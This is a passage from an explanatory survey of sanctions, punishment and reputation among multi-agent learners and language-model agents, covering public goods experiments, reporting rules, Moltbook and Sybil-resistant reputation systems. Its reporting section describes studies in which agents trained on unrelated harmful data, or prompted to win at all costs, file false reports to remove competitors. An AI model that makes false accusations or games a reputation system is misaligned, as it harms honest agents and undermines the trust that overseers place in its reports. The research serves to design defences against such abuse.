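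Yaman and colleagues explain that the model would not work if individuals could choose whether to sanction, because a hunter would have more food if it stopped paying the cleaners. They justify making sanctions compulsory by assuming a *metanorm*, a norm that requires members to sanction as the group does. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) object that the model does not include the metanorm itself. As a result, nobody in the model can punish unfairly or leave the punishing to others, which are two of the main ways real sanction systems fail.

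### Penalties from peers and penalties from a supervisor

Several later designs also give the agent no choice about whether to punish. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent trains a network to recognise which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. A formula then sets the penalty, which is larger for more harmful actions and, in the main tests, reduces the punisher's reward as much as the target's. The formula also makes punishment less likely if earlier penalties have not reduced the other agent's offences.

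A public goods game with five agents shows how this deters. The game triples the pot, so an agent that puts in 1 unit gets back 0.6 of it and loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor δ, contributing pays when

4δ > 0.4

or when δ is above 0.1. In simulations the fine had to be somewhat higher. All the agents cooperated at 0.3 or more, and at 0.2 they did so only if punishing was fairly cheap.

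The inequality omits the cost of punishing because an agent has to pay it whether or not it contributes. The agent therefore can't learn to save money by leaving the punishing to others. Tang and colleagues report better results than rival methods in four more complex games as well, though they acknowledge that all their environments are relatively simple. Punishment had to be accurately targeted to work. In a coin-collecting game, replacing the trained network with a random one cut the collective reward from 24.6 to almost nothing.

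These agents punish what hurts them, which is closer to retaliation than to a shared norm. This works well in games where the same acts hurt everyone, but the linen buyers had a harder problem because each had her own idea of a breach. Under the formula, an agent that never responds to punishment also receives less of it, which is a problem for sanction sensitivity.

Other researchers rely on a central system. Alqithami's (2025) *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems) describes a supervisor that logs events, watches for signs that violations are increasing, estimates which agents are responsible and intervenes. Designers define in advance what counts as a violation. The supervisor can reduce an agent's reward, restrict its communication, or install a "policy patch" that blocks the forbidden action. Alqithami tested the framework and several alternatives in 87,480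 simulation runs. The framework produced fewer violations than ordinary learning in 96 per cent of the settings, with a median reduction of 11.9 per cent.

The penalties seem to have contributed very little to the reduction in violations. In one game, agents share a limited resource and an excessive request counts as a violation. With 50 agents, the violation rate was 0.754 for ordinary learners and 0.626 under the full framework. The rate was still 0.754 when the supervisor could only reduce rewards, and 0.627 when it could only install patches. These figures do not support Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are sufficient. A patch is also not a sanction in the sense used here, because it makes the violation impossible and would work equally well on an agent indifferent to every penalty.

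Agents that design their own rules may also prefer central penalties. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about rules for their simulated societies in 30 runs. Many of their rules mentioned penalties, but these always came from an overseer or the simulation. No group proposed that members pay to punish one another, although an evolutionary search found such a rule.

The table shows how the main designs divide up the work.

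| Design | What settles which acts are punishable | Who punishes | Why they punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | The group's past sanctions | Peers | An internal reward |
| Yaman and colleagues | A search for the best norm for the group | Peers | They cannot refuse |
| Tang and colleagues | Harm to the punisher | Peers | A formula requires it |
| Alqithami | The designers | A supervisor | Its program requires it |

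### Would self-interest be enough?

Only Vinitsky and colleagues' agents choose whether to punish, and they have a built-in reward for punishing with the group. The researchers defend this reward by citing evidence that people have a similar motive. It is a weaker assumption than the bounty in the berry world because it doesn't specify which acts to punish, and the reward is also smaller. In Allelopathic Harvest, a correct zap earns an internal reward of 0.2, a fifth of the value of an ordinary berry. Still, the experiment builds in a motive to enforce whatever norm emerges. The ordinary learners in the comparison lacked both this reward and the classifier's prediction, so the results don't show how much the reward contributes on its own.

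A motivation of this kind can also dominate an agent's behaviour. Tang and colleagues tested a method they call CNM in the coin game, and both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. They cite the division-of-labour study for this method, but it is unclear how closely their version follows the original. The original could in principle fail in the same way, because if everyone zaps all the time, every classifier will predict a zap in every situation and every zap will earn the bonus.

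Tang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that punishing is rewarding in itself, but their own results suggest why researchers keep assuming it. When they gave standard learners an ordinary option to punish, which reduced the punisher's own reward, most failed to learn to use it effectively. Each agent does better if another agent does the punishing, which is known as the *second-order free-rider problem*. Punishing those who fail to punish only moves the problem up a level, because each agent also does better if another does that punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that a group can stop the regress by collecting contributions to a fund for fines before anyone offends, but this is a step towards central enforcement.

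They also describe a way for punishers to benefit without needing a special motive to punish. If others can see who punishes fairly and can choose whom to deal with, a fair punisher may gain a good reputation and attract better partners. In their simulations with learning agents, punishment by victims encouraged cooperation, and it worked better when agents also had reputations and could choose their partners. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than punishment by victims, and the two together led to the most. Total reward, however, was highest when only victims punished. Every penalty reduces the reward of both sides, so more punishment can increase cooperation while lowering total reward.

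This explanation needs no built-in wish to punish, but an agent that competes for partners can gain by punishing a well-behaved rival to damage its standing. Dasgupta and Musolesi say that reputation and partner choice have little effect on cooperation in large populations unless punishment supports them. It is therefore uncertain whether reputation and partner choice can make up for what punishers lose by punishing in a group of thousands. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers had a different selfish reason to punish, to keep the joint boycott going, but that reason also weakened as the group grew.

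How a wish to punish could arise may matter less for artificial agents, because a developer can build one in. But an operator whose agent never refuses to trade with a cheat avoids the losses from boycotting and still benefits from the boycotts of others, so each operator has a reason to switch the wish off. The free-rider problem would then reappear among the operators. An agent that punishes because it gains from doing so would not create that conflict, provided that the operator gains too.

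## How do language-model agents behave when they can punish and be punished?

Most agents in the simulations described so far learned from penalties while they played. Language-model agents' weights normally stay fixed while they run, but a sanction can still affect their behavior in three ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts and who controls it.

### How a sanction reaches a language model

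Suppose again that an agent runs a web shop and has shipped eight bolts of linen instead of ten. The buyers' simplest option is to tell it so. A language model responds to the text it is given, called its *context*, which includes the operator's instructions, recent messages and the results of any tools the agent has used. A complaint or a notice of a fine becomes part of the context and can influence every decision the agent makes while it stays there. The influence ends when the instance stops or the software drops old text to make room for new. Anyone who can message the agent can use this method, although the operator can filter the messages.

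The surrounding software can also save the complaint in the agent's memory. The effect then lasts as long as the complaint stays there and the software keeps retrieving it. The operator controls both storage and retrieval, and an operator who profits from giving short measure may prefer an agent that forgets complaints about it.

The third route is retraining. If the developer trains the model further and gives it less reward for shipping short, the effect lasts in every later copy until further training changes it. Such an agent is sanction-sensitive by construction, as the berry learners were. But the buyers can't retrain the model, because that requires holding its weights. Usually only the developer holds them, though the operator can too if the developer has published them. Retraining also changes the agents in other shops, including those that always shipped in full.

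A platform can also restrict an agent without influencing its decisions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines and bans into reward penalties for agents that are still learning, and into operational restrictions for language-model agents. A platform might reject an agent's output and make it try again under tighter constraints, or lower its score so that it gets fewer valuable transactions. These measures restrict even an agent that is indifferent to them, but they change its choices only if information about them enters its context, memory or training.

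In most of the experiments below, punishment affects an agent through its context. In several of them, an agent sees only the last five rounds, so by round 9 it can no longer see a fine from round 3.

### Agents that choose whether to allow sanctions

Early experiments with language-model agents mostly tested whether they would cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) showed that repeated interaction and selection between generations can produce various social norms among agents. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would also spend their own resources on enforcement, adapting an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006.

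Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and share equally among the members. In the sanctioning group, each member then gets another 20 tokens. It can spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one, and it keeps whatever it doesn't spend. If nobody in this group sanctions, each member ends the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

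Agents in this game need few tokens to deter free-riding through punishment. When all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, each token an agent contributes returns 1.6/7 of a token to it, or about 0.23. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens therefore gains about 15.4 by free-riding. Six tokens spent on punishment would take 18 from it, so each of the other six agents needs to spend only one. To offset the same gain with rewards, they would have to give it 16 tokens in total every round, whereas they spend nothing on punishment in rounds when the threat alone works.

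The prompts explain the rules and the recent history but don't tell the agents what to aim for, so whether an agent tries to maximise its tokens depends on the model. The researchers shuffle the agents' labels every round, so no agent can build a reputation or track an offender from one round to the next.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
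|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

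The last five rows show *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in a long intermediate text before they answer. They contributed 27 to 63 per cent of their tokens, compared with 69 to 94 per cent for the other models. More than two thirds of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, and its groups eventually stopped contributing. The researchers ran most models five times, but ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once because of the expense, so those two rows are weak evidence.

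Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite. The most cooperative models hardly punished at all. In one of the models that punished more, o3-mini at medium effort, sanctions used up most of what the agents gained by cooperating. Its agents always joined the sanctioning group, and their contributions alone would have left each of them with about 46.6 tokens a round. They ended with 41.5, barely more than if they had all contributed nothing. The loss came from punishments, since each one destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another.

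Reasoning models are not necessarily worse candidates for a sanction-based norm system, because cooperating and responding to sanctions are different things. o1-mini justified contributing nothing on the grounds that its group had no mechanism to enforce cooperation, so free-riding would earn it the most. The linen seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model reasons similarly, delivering in full only under threat of a joint boycott. An agent like this might respond well to sanctions if it could not move to a group without them. An agent that contributes almost everything, as Llama-3.3-70B did, might do so because it expects sanctions, or whether or not it expects them.

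The experiment can't settle this, because the agents picked their own group and the cooperative ones may have preferred the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that models which rely heavily on rewards understand deterrence. When they had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their choices, cooperative agents offered cooperative arguments far more often than defecting agents did. This is only suggestive, since the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

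### Does the option to punish raise contributions?

A more direct test is to have the same group play a game with and without punishment. In one well-known human experiment, the option to punish raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20. Two studies from 2026 gave language-model agents nearly the same game, with four players and ten rounds, in which a player could spend one token to make another player lose three. Neither study found an effect close to the one in humans.

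In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5. With punishment available, final-round contributions fell at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Poorly targeted punishment may partly explain the drop. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which discouraged contributing. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors.

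People sometimes punish high contributors too, often to retaliate against those who punished them. Teo found almost no relation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. In two of the three models with this pattern, it was already present in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" did not explain the pattern either. The study is a working draft, and Teo treats the finding about whom agents punish as secondary because it doesn't vary consistently with model size.

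The other study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), covers more models. It ran 12, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and could compare final contributions with and without punishment for nine. The option to punish significantly lowered contributions in four of these, by up to 53 per cent of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment tended to show the largest falls. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

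These comparisons are harder to interpret than the human one. Human contributions usually decline over the ten rounds, so punishment has room to raise them. Most of Bin Tareaf's models contributed at least as much at the end as at the start, and several gave nearly everything even without the threat of punishment, so punishment had more room to lower their contributions than to raise them. The drops in contributions under punishment still show that receiving a penalty, or just being able to penalise others, can make an agent contribute less.

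By contrast, agents in the public-goods task in *Bias Cascade* (2026) used punishment in every run, and final contributions were always higher with it than without. Contributions stayed high after the first punishments, even though the agents didn't punish again. This is consistent with effective deterrence, where a credible threat seldom has to be carried out.

The conflict is less surprising given how easily these agents change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the game. Bin Tareaf tested models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, and telling another model to think step by step lowered its rate by 99 points. The second result fits the low contributions of the reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*,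 but such large shifts also make results from one model with one prompt weak evidence about language-model agents in general.

Bin Tareaf ran a further test that is more relevant to sanction sensitivity. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing. He changed the rule so that the second player received 40 points for rejecting, which made it profitable to reject any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold correctly, rejecting offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games and accepting offers of 40 or more. Three others never developed a threshold, and one of these accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

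A threat can deter an agent only if the agent takes the size of the loss into account. The model that tracked the changed payoff was the only one in the set trained for reasoning, so reasoning may make an agent both quicker to free-ride and easier to deter. One small model isn't much evidence for this, and the models in all these games are either small or date from early 2025 or before. Much stronger models are now in use, and they may differ in how readily they free-ride and how easily they are deterred.

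### When agents can report one another

The agents in these games had to give something up to punish. Agents that compete for customers, by contrast, may have a selfish reason to punish, because each violator they get rid of is one fewer competitor. This could solve the free-rider problem that learning agents faced, but it also gives agents an equally good reason to accuse innocent competitors.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied both effects in three simulated environments:

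- **Social media.** Agents advertise products and earn a point for every vote their posts get from 64 simulated users. They must follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, such as a ban on deceptive product claims.
- **Chatbots.** Two agents at a time answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing.** Agents take fish from a shared lake. The stock regrows, but overfishing can destroy it for everyone. The rules come from a United Nations code for responsible fisheries.

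Each simulation lasts 15 rounds. The researchers state the norms in the prompt, so the agents don't have to work out from one another's conduct which acts count as violations. Any agent may report another for a violation, and the penalty is removal, after which the target earns nothing for the rest of the run. A separate language model judges which agents actually broke a rule. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents and tended to miss violations rather than flag false ones.

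Half the agents are "good" and half are "bad". Some bad agents run on a model further trained on harmful advice or insecure computer code, neither of which is related to the three environments. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can lead a model to misbehave much more broadly. The matching good agents received the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code. Other bad agents run on the ordinary model with a prompt that tells them to win at all costs. Two stronger versions of the prompt also hint at, or ask for, misuse of the reporting system.

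At first, any report removed its target immediately. On social media and among the chatbots, the agents trained on unrelated bad data filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents. As a result, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to abuse the system. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their intermediate reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

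In the fishing environment, the same kind of bad agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the reporter's incentives. An advertiser benefits when any competitor is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent benefits most when agents that overfish are removed, so it has a reason to report real violators.

Instructions could override this. When the prompt told bad agents only to win aggressively, they filed false reports in the fishing environment at far higher rates than the agents with bad training, and most of the population was gone within three rounds.

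The researchers repeated the test with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and again found mostly false reports in the two competitive environments. Using more of the bad training data led to more false reports. Increasing the number of agents made little difference, perhaps because a false report is worth filing however many competitors there are. The environments are simplified and their populations sharply divided, so although the results show that this kind of abuse can arise without instruction, they don't establish how common it would be among commercial agents.

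### Five ways of handling a report

Ye and Steinhardt kept reporting voluntary and removal as the penalty, and compared five rules for deciding what happens after a report.

The original rule is called Naive. Under Checked, a small language model examines the target's recent actions and removes the target only if it is confident that a violation occurred. A liar faces no penalty and can try again in the next round. Backfire removes the reporter whenever the check rejects the report. This deters lying, but it also punishes honest mistakes, and the small model makes mistakes too.

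RepVote instead keeps a reliability score for each reporter:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

where *v* is the number of its reports that turned out valid and *f* the number that turned out false. A newcomer starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the target, and a check takes place once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough. After a single false report, an agent's score drops to 1/2, and it needs support from someone else or a second report of its own. A persistent liar gradually loses all influence.

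But an agent can protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. If one report in three is true, the score never falls below 1/3, however many lies the agent tells. EscRepVote closes this gap by making each further false report more damaging than the last:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *k* sets how heavily false reports weigh. With *k* = 3, the two scores compare as follows.

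| Reports so far | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 90 valid, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.36 |

The last row shows a weakness that 15 rounds are unlikely to expose. A reporter that is right nine times out of ten has a score of 0.73 after ten reports, but only 0.36 after a hundred and 0.06 after a thousand. The penalties keep growing while the credit for a true report stays the same, so even a careful reporter eventually loses its influence. A platform that used this rule for months would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

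Ye and Steinhardt compare the rules by tracking, over the 15 rounds, the share of violators each rule has removed and the share of compliant agents it has removed by mistake. They combine these into a ratio that equals 1 if removal is random. A ratio of 2 means that the rule removes violators at about twice the rate it removes compliant agents. The first three columns of figures below are for the bad agents with unrelated bad training. The last column gives each rule's worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent.

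| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

No rule is best in every setting. Backfire does very well when bad agents are explicitly prompted to misuse reports, reaching 6.83 among the chatbots, because reckless accusers quickly get themselves removed. It does worse than chance when lies are less frequent and honest mistakes make up more of the rejected reports. EscRepVote ranks first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. In the comparison Ye and Steinhardt highlight, the improvement over Naive amounts to about half as many wrongful removals for the same share of violators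 caught.

The ratio leaves out how many violators are still active at the end, so a rule that removes very few agents can score high if it chooses them well. EscRepVote is slower than Backfire to remove bad agents in some settings, because a liar under EscRepVote only loses influence and stays until others report it for something else.

Both reputation rules also depend on the check. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), agents rate one another after each transaction, and honest ratings are the only protection against slander. Slanderers did almost no harm while they were a minority, but as they approached half the population, the system misjudged nearly all the honest agents they had rated. Half the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations are also bad, but their reputation rules can still work because reports only determine which cases get checked, and something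 outside the population determines who is guilty. The court or guild in Hadfield and Weingast's account has a similar role.

Another defence against false reports is to make the reporter put down a deposit. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes this for agents that report secret collusion. The reporter earns a reward *r* if the system accepts the report and loses its deposit *D* if not. If a false report has a chance *q* of being accepted, filing one pays only when

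*q* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

so a good enough check and a large enough deposit make lying unprofitable. Among competing advertisers, though, a successful lie also removes a competitor, and the deposit would have to outweigh that gain too. An honest reporter who fears losing the deposit by mistake may then decide to stay silent.

### Removal and changed conduct

Ye and Steinhardt describe their rules as a way to shape agents' behaviour, but their comparison measures whether the right agents are removed. They label each agent once per run, as a violator if it broke any norm at any point and as compliant otherwise, so the measure doesn't distinguish agents that reform from agents that keep breaking norms. If an agent posts a deceptive advertisement in round 2, sees a competitor removed for the same thing and posts honestly from then on, removing it in round 10 still counts as a success.

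Removing an agent protects the others from further harm, but it would do so just as well if no agent could respond to a threat. Testing whether the threat of removal deters agents would require comparing how often the same kinds of agent break the norms with and without it, while they are still active. Deterrence is possible because the agents read about the norms and the reporting system in their prompts, and the public-goods results give reasons both to expect it and to doubt it.

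Removal is also an extreme penalty. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that a group of agents needs institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and warns that one punishment can lead to a cascade of others. Permanent removal is neither proportional nor reversible. The removed agent has no later round in which to behave better, so removal can affect conduct only as a threat. In an open system, the operator might also restart the agent under another name, and its record would be lost.

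### Norm enforcement on Moltbook

Researchers designed the situations that agents faced in all these experiments. Moltbook, an online forum that opened in January 2026, looked like a chance to see what agents do when left alone. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people could watch. Most of the agents ran on a framework called OpenClaw, which prompts an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

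The best evidence of enforcement there comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers a month of activity by about 148,000 agents. More than half of the roughly one million posts were machine-readable commands for trading a token, and about 356,000 of these appeared on 9 February alone. Many were posted in communities unrelated to tokens. *MoltNet* examined 886 distinct posts in such communities that discussed the influx of commands in ordinary language, and a language model classified 305 of them as complaints. One objected that every other post was "mint spam" and that there was no actual conversation.

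Criticism counts as a sanction if it makes the violator worse off, and agents complained about the token commands even in communities the commands hadn't reached. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of enforcement across community boundaries, but it isn't clearly third-party punishment, because an agent that reads the whole site suffers from the spam wherever it posts its complaint. The complaints were also rare, at roughly one for every 2,000 token commands on the site. Even if the spammers read them and cared, they had very little chance of being criticised for any one command. The spam subsided after 9 February, but the timing alone doesn't show that criticism contributed.

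There is some evidence that agents responded to approval. Feng and colleagues report that agents, especially popular ones, made more of their posts after their most successful one than before it. Approval may have encouraged them to keep posting, but it may also be that early posts on a new and much-discussed site attracted the most votes, in which case most of an agent's posts would come later anyway.

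*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that posts containing instructions drew more warnings in reply than other posts. Its crude method identifies instructions by words such as "use" or "run" and warnings by words such as "unsafe" or "risky", so an ordinary technical discussion could count as both. The paper also assumes that no person wrote any of the content.

That assumption is doubtful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and frequent intervention by its owner should make them irregular. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent had a regular pattern, which suggested autonomy, and 54.8 per cent had an irregular one, which suggested human influence. The rest fell in between. After a security breach closed the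 site for 44 hours, owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular patterns, which supports the idea that attentive people were involved.

The timing method can err in both directions. An agent may post irregularly because its computer was off or because little on the site interested it. Li also found no association between timing and promotional or similar content. An agent that posts regularly may still be following its owner's instruction to complain about spam. The complaints in Feng and colleagues' study could therefore have come from agents applying a norm they had picked up on the site, from agents carrying out instructions, or from people posting through an agent's account. The breach had shown that anyone could post as any agent.

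Moltbook therefore shows that accounts belonging to agents criticised spam. It doesn't establish that the agents enforced a norm of their own, let alone that any spammer changed its behaviour in response. It would also be hard to identify the spammers. Li cites security researchers who say that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and that one person could control hundreds of them.

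## Can an AI agent be held to a reputation?

The spammers on Moltbook would have been hard to shame even with a list of their names, because one owner could post under hundreds of them. A *reputation* is a record of past conduct attached to a name, which people consult before dealing with whoever uses that name. It informs buyers who have never met the merchant. It is also a sanction, since buyers who read about the two missing bolts of linen will buy elsewhere. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) gives examples of both from online platforms. Sellers with a good history on eBay can charge more, and Uber may permanently remove a driver whose rating falls below a threshold.

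A record can inform buyers without changing the behavior of the thing it describes. Breakdown statistics help people choose a car, but the prospect of bad statistics doesn't make a car run better. Similarly, a record might predict what an AI agent will do, but the prospect of a bad record might not make the agent behave better.

### When a good record is worth having

People often help strangers who can never return the favour. One explanation is *indirect reciprocity*, in which the helper gains a good reputation and somebody else later helps her because of it. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with players who meet in random pairs. One player in each pair can give up a payoff *c* to give the other a larger payoff *b*. Helping raises the helper's public score by one point, and refusing lowers it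 by one. Players decide whether to help based on their partner's score.

Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation can last only if

*q* > *c*/*b*

where *q* is the probability that a player knows its partner's score. A simplified version shows where this comes from. Suppose that players help everyone except those they know to be refusers, and that each player gives and receives equally often. A helper pays *c* in one role and receives *b* in the other, so it earns *b* − *c*. A refuser pays nothing and still gets help from partners who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Helping is the better policy when *b* − *c* is larger than (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to the condition above.

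If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 4, helping is the better choice only when a partner's chance of knowing an agent's record is above 0.25. At 0.4, a helper earns 3 points and a refuser earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If half of the agents then change their names, their old records become useless and the average chance falls to 0.2. A refuser can now expect 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, more than a helper's 3, so cooperation fails. A refuser that takes a new name after every refusal gets the full 4, because nobody ever knows its record.

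Hu and colleagues present the condition as both necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but Nowak and Sigmund claim only that it is necessary. In one of their simulations, 100 players averaged two or three interactions in a lifetime, and more successful players left more offspring. Within 166 generations, the whole population helped anyone whose score wasn't negative. When the simulation also included rare random mutations, cooperation came and went. Players who helped everybody gradually replaced those who helped selectively, and players who refused to help then exploited them.

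*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later studies found another problem with the simple score: it cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to help by mistake. A player loses a point for turning away anyone, even a known refuser, so it has a reason to keep helping refusers. Eight norms that are more discriminating avoid this problem, and *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes them as both stable and fully cooperative. But judging whether a refusal was justified requires the records of both the player who refused and the player who was turned away, so one change of name can spoil the assessment of two agents.

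### What a free change of name does to a market

On many websites, anyone can get a new name for free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models how much cooperation is possible under these conditions. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. In each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of newcomers replaces them. Players can look up the full history of any name, but they can't tell a newcomer from an existing player with a new name. They also occasionally make mistakes.

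When players have fixed names, nearly everyone cooperates. Players can sustain this by refusing to cooperate for one round with anyone who cheated in the round before. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer.

Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that veterans cheat them some of the time and they tolerate it until they become veterans themselves. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave each round, and that veterans collect dues from newcomers with probability *d*. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains 1 extra point. If it returns under a new name, nine in ten of its partners will be veterans, and it will get −1 instead of 1 each time one of them collects dues. The other one in ten will be newcomers, and it will miss the extra point it could have collected from them with probability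 *d*. Changing its name therefore loses it 0.9 × 2*d* + 0.1 × *d* = 1.9*d* points on average. Because the player had a one in ten chance of leaving anyway, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1.9*d* = 1.71*d*. This cancels the gain from cheating once *d* is about 58 per cent.

Friedman and Resnick then proved that, in a large population with rare mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than this one. The average payoff per round can be at most about

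1 − α/(2 − α)

where 1 stands for full cooperation. With a tenth of the players leaving each round, this is about 0.95. The proof covers turnover of up to 30 per cent, at which point the value is about 0.82. Hu and colleagues summarise the result by writing that "cooperation collapses" when names are free. The theorem is less dramatic than that. Most cooperation survives, but honest newcomers pay for it, since nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

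The model only partly fits a market of AI agents. It assumes that players persist whatever names they use and care about future earnings, which is truer of an operator than of an instance that stops running within the hour. It also assumes that each player uses one name at a time, so the theorem does not cover an operator who runs a thousand copies at once.

A reputation also protects a customer only up to what it is worth to the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the agent's choice between keeping its reputation and absconding with the value a customer has entrusted to it. An agent that absconds loses its reputation and has to build another. As an invented example, suppose an agent earns 5 more per job than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs 40 jobs to catch up. The agent's reputation is then worth about 200. A customer is fairly safe entrusting it with 150 but not with 1,000, however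 good its record looks.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to limit each person to one identifier per site or market. A trusted intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies the identifier without seeing it, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Players then refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't use a certified identifier. Friedman and Resnick prefer this to an entry fee, which may keep out poorer participants and still be too small to deter rich ones.

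Their scheme works because the issuer can count people. An issuer of identifiers for AI agents would first have to decide what gets one. If every instance qualifies, anyone can still get a new name by starting another instance. If each set of weights gets one identifier, thousands of unrelated shops using the same model would share a single record. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of agent products, most of which rely on just three model families. One identifier per operator would be easiest to check, but the record would then be the operator's reputation, not the agent's.

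### Accounts that vouch for one another

An agent with a bad record can start again under a new identity, or it can inflate its record with fake praise. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat these as separate threats, called *whitewashing* and *Sybil attacks*. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many accounts and has them report good dealings with one another.

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that *symmetric* reputation systems can't withstand attacks that use fake accounts. In a symmetric system, scores depend only on the pattern of reports, so renaming the accounts wouldn't change them. An attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of fake accounts, with one in the position of the best-rated honest member. The system then has to give that fake account the same score as the honest member.

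Systems that score accounts from a particular user's viewpoint can do better, and Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes such personal scores as a necessary condition for resisting the attack. In one design, trust flows outwards from the user through links between accounts, and the capacity of each link depends on how much good work one account has done for the other. Suppose a buyer has received 5 units of good work from an agent, and the agent creates a thousand fake accounts and gives them glowing reports. All the trust that reaches a fake has to pass through the agent first, so no fake can score above 5.

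That is resistance in Cheng and Friedman's sense, which concerns how high any single account's score can climb. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attacker may still gain from all the accounts together. If the buyer does small favours for anyone with a score of 5, a thousand fake accounts can collect a thousand favours in return for the original 5 units of work. The paper sets out stricter requirements that keep the total gain in proportion to the work the attacker has really done.

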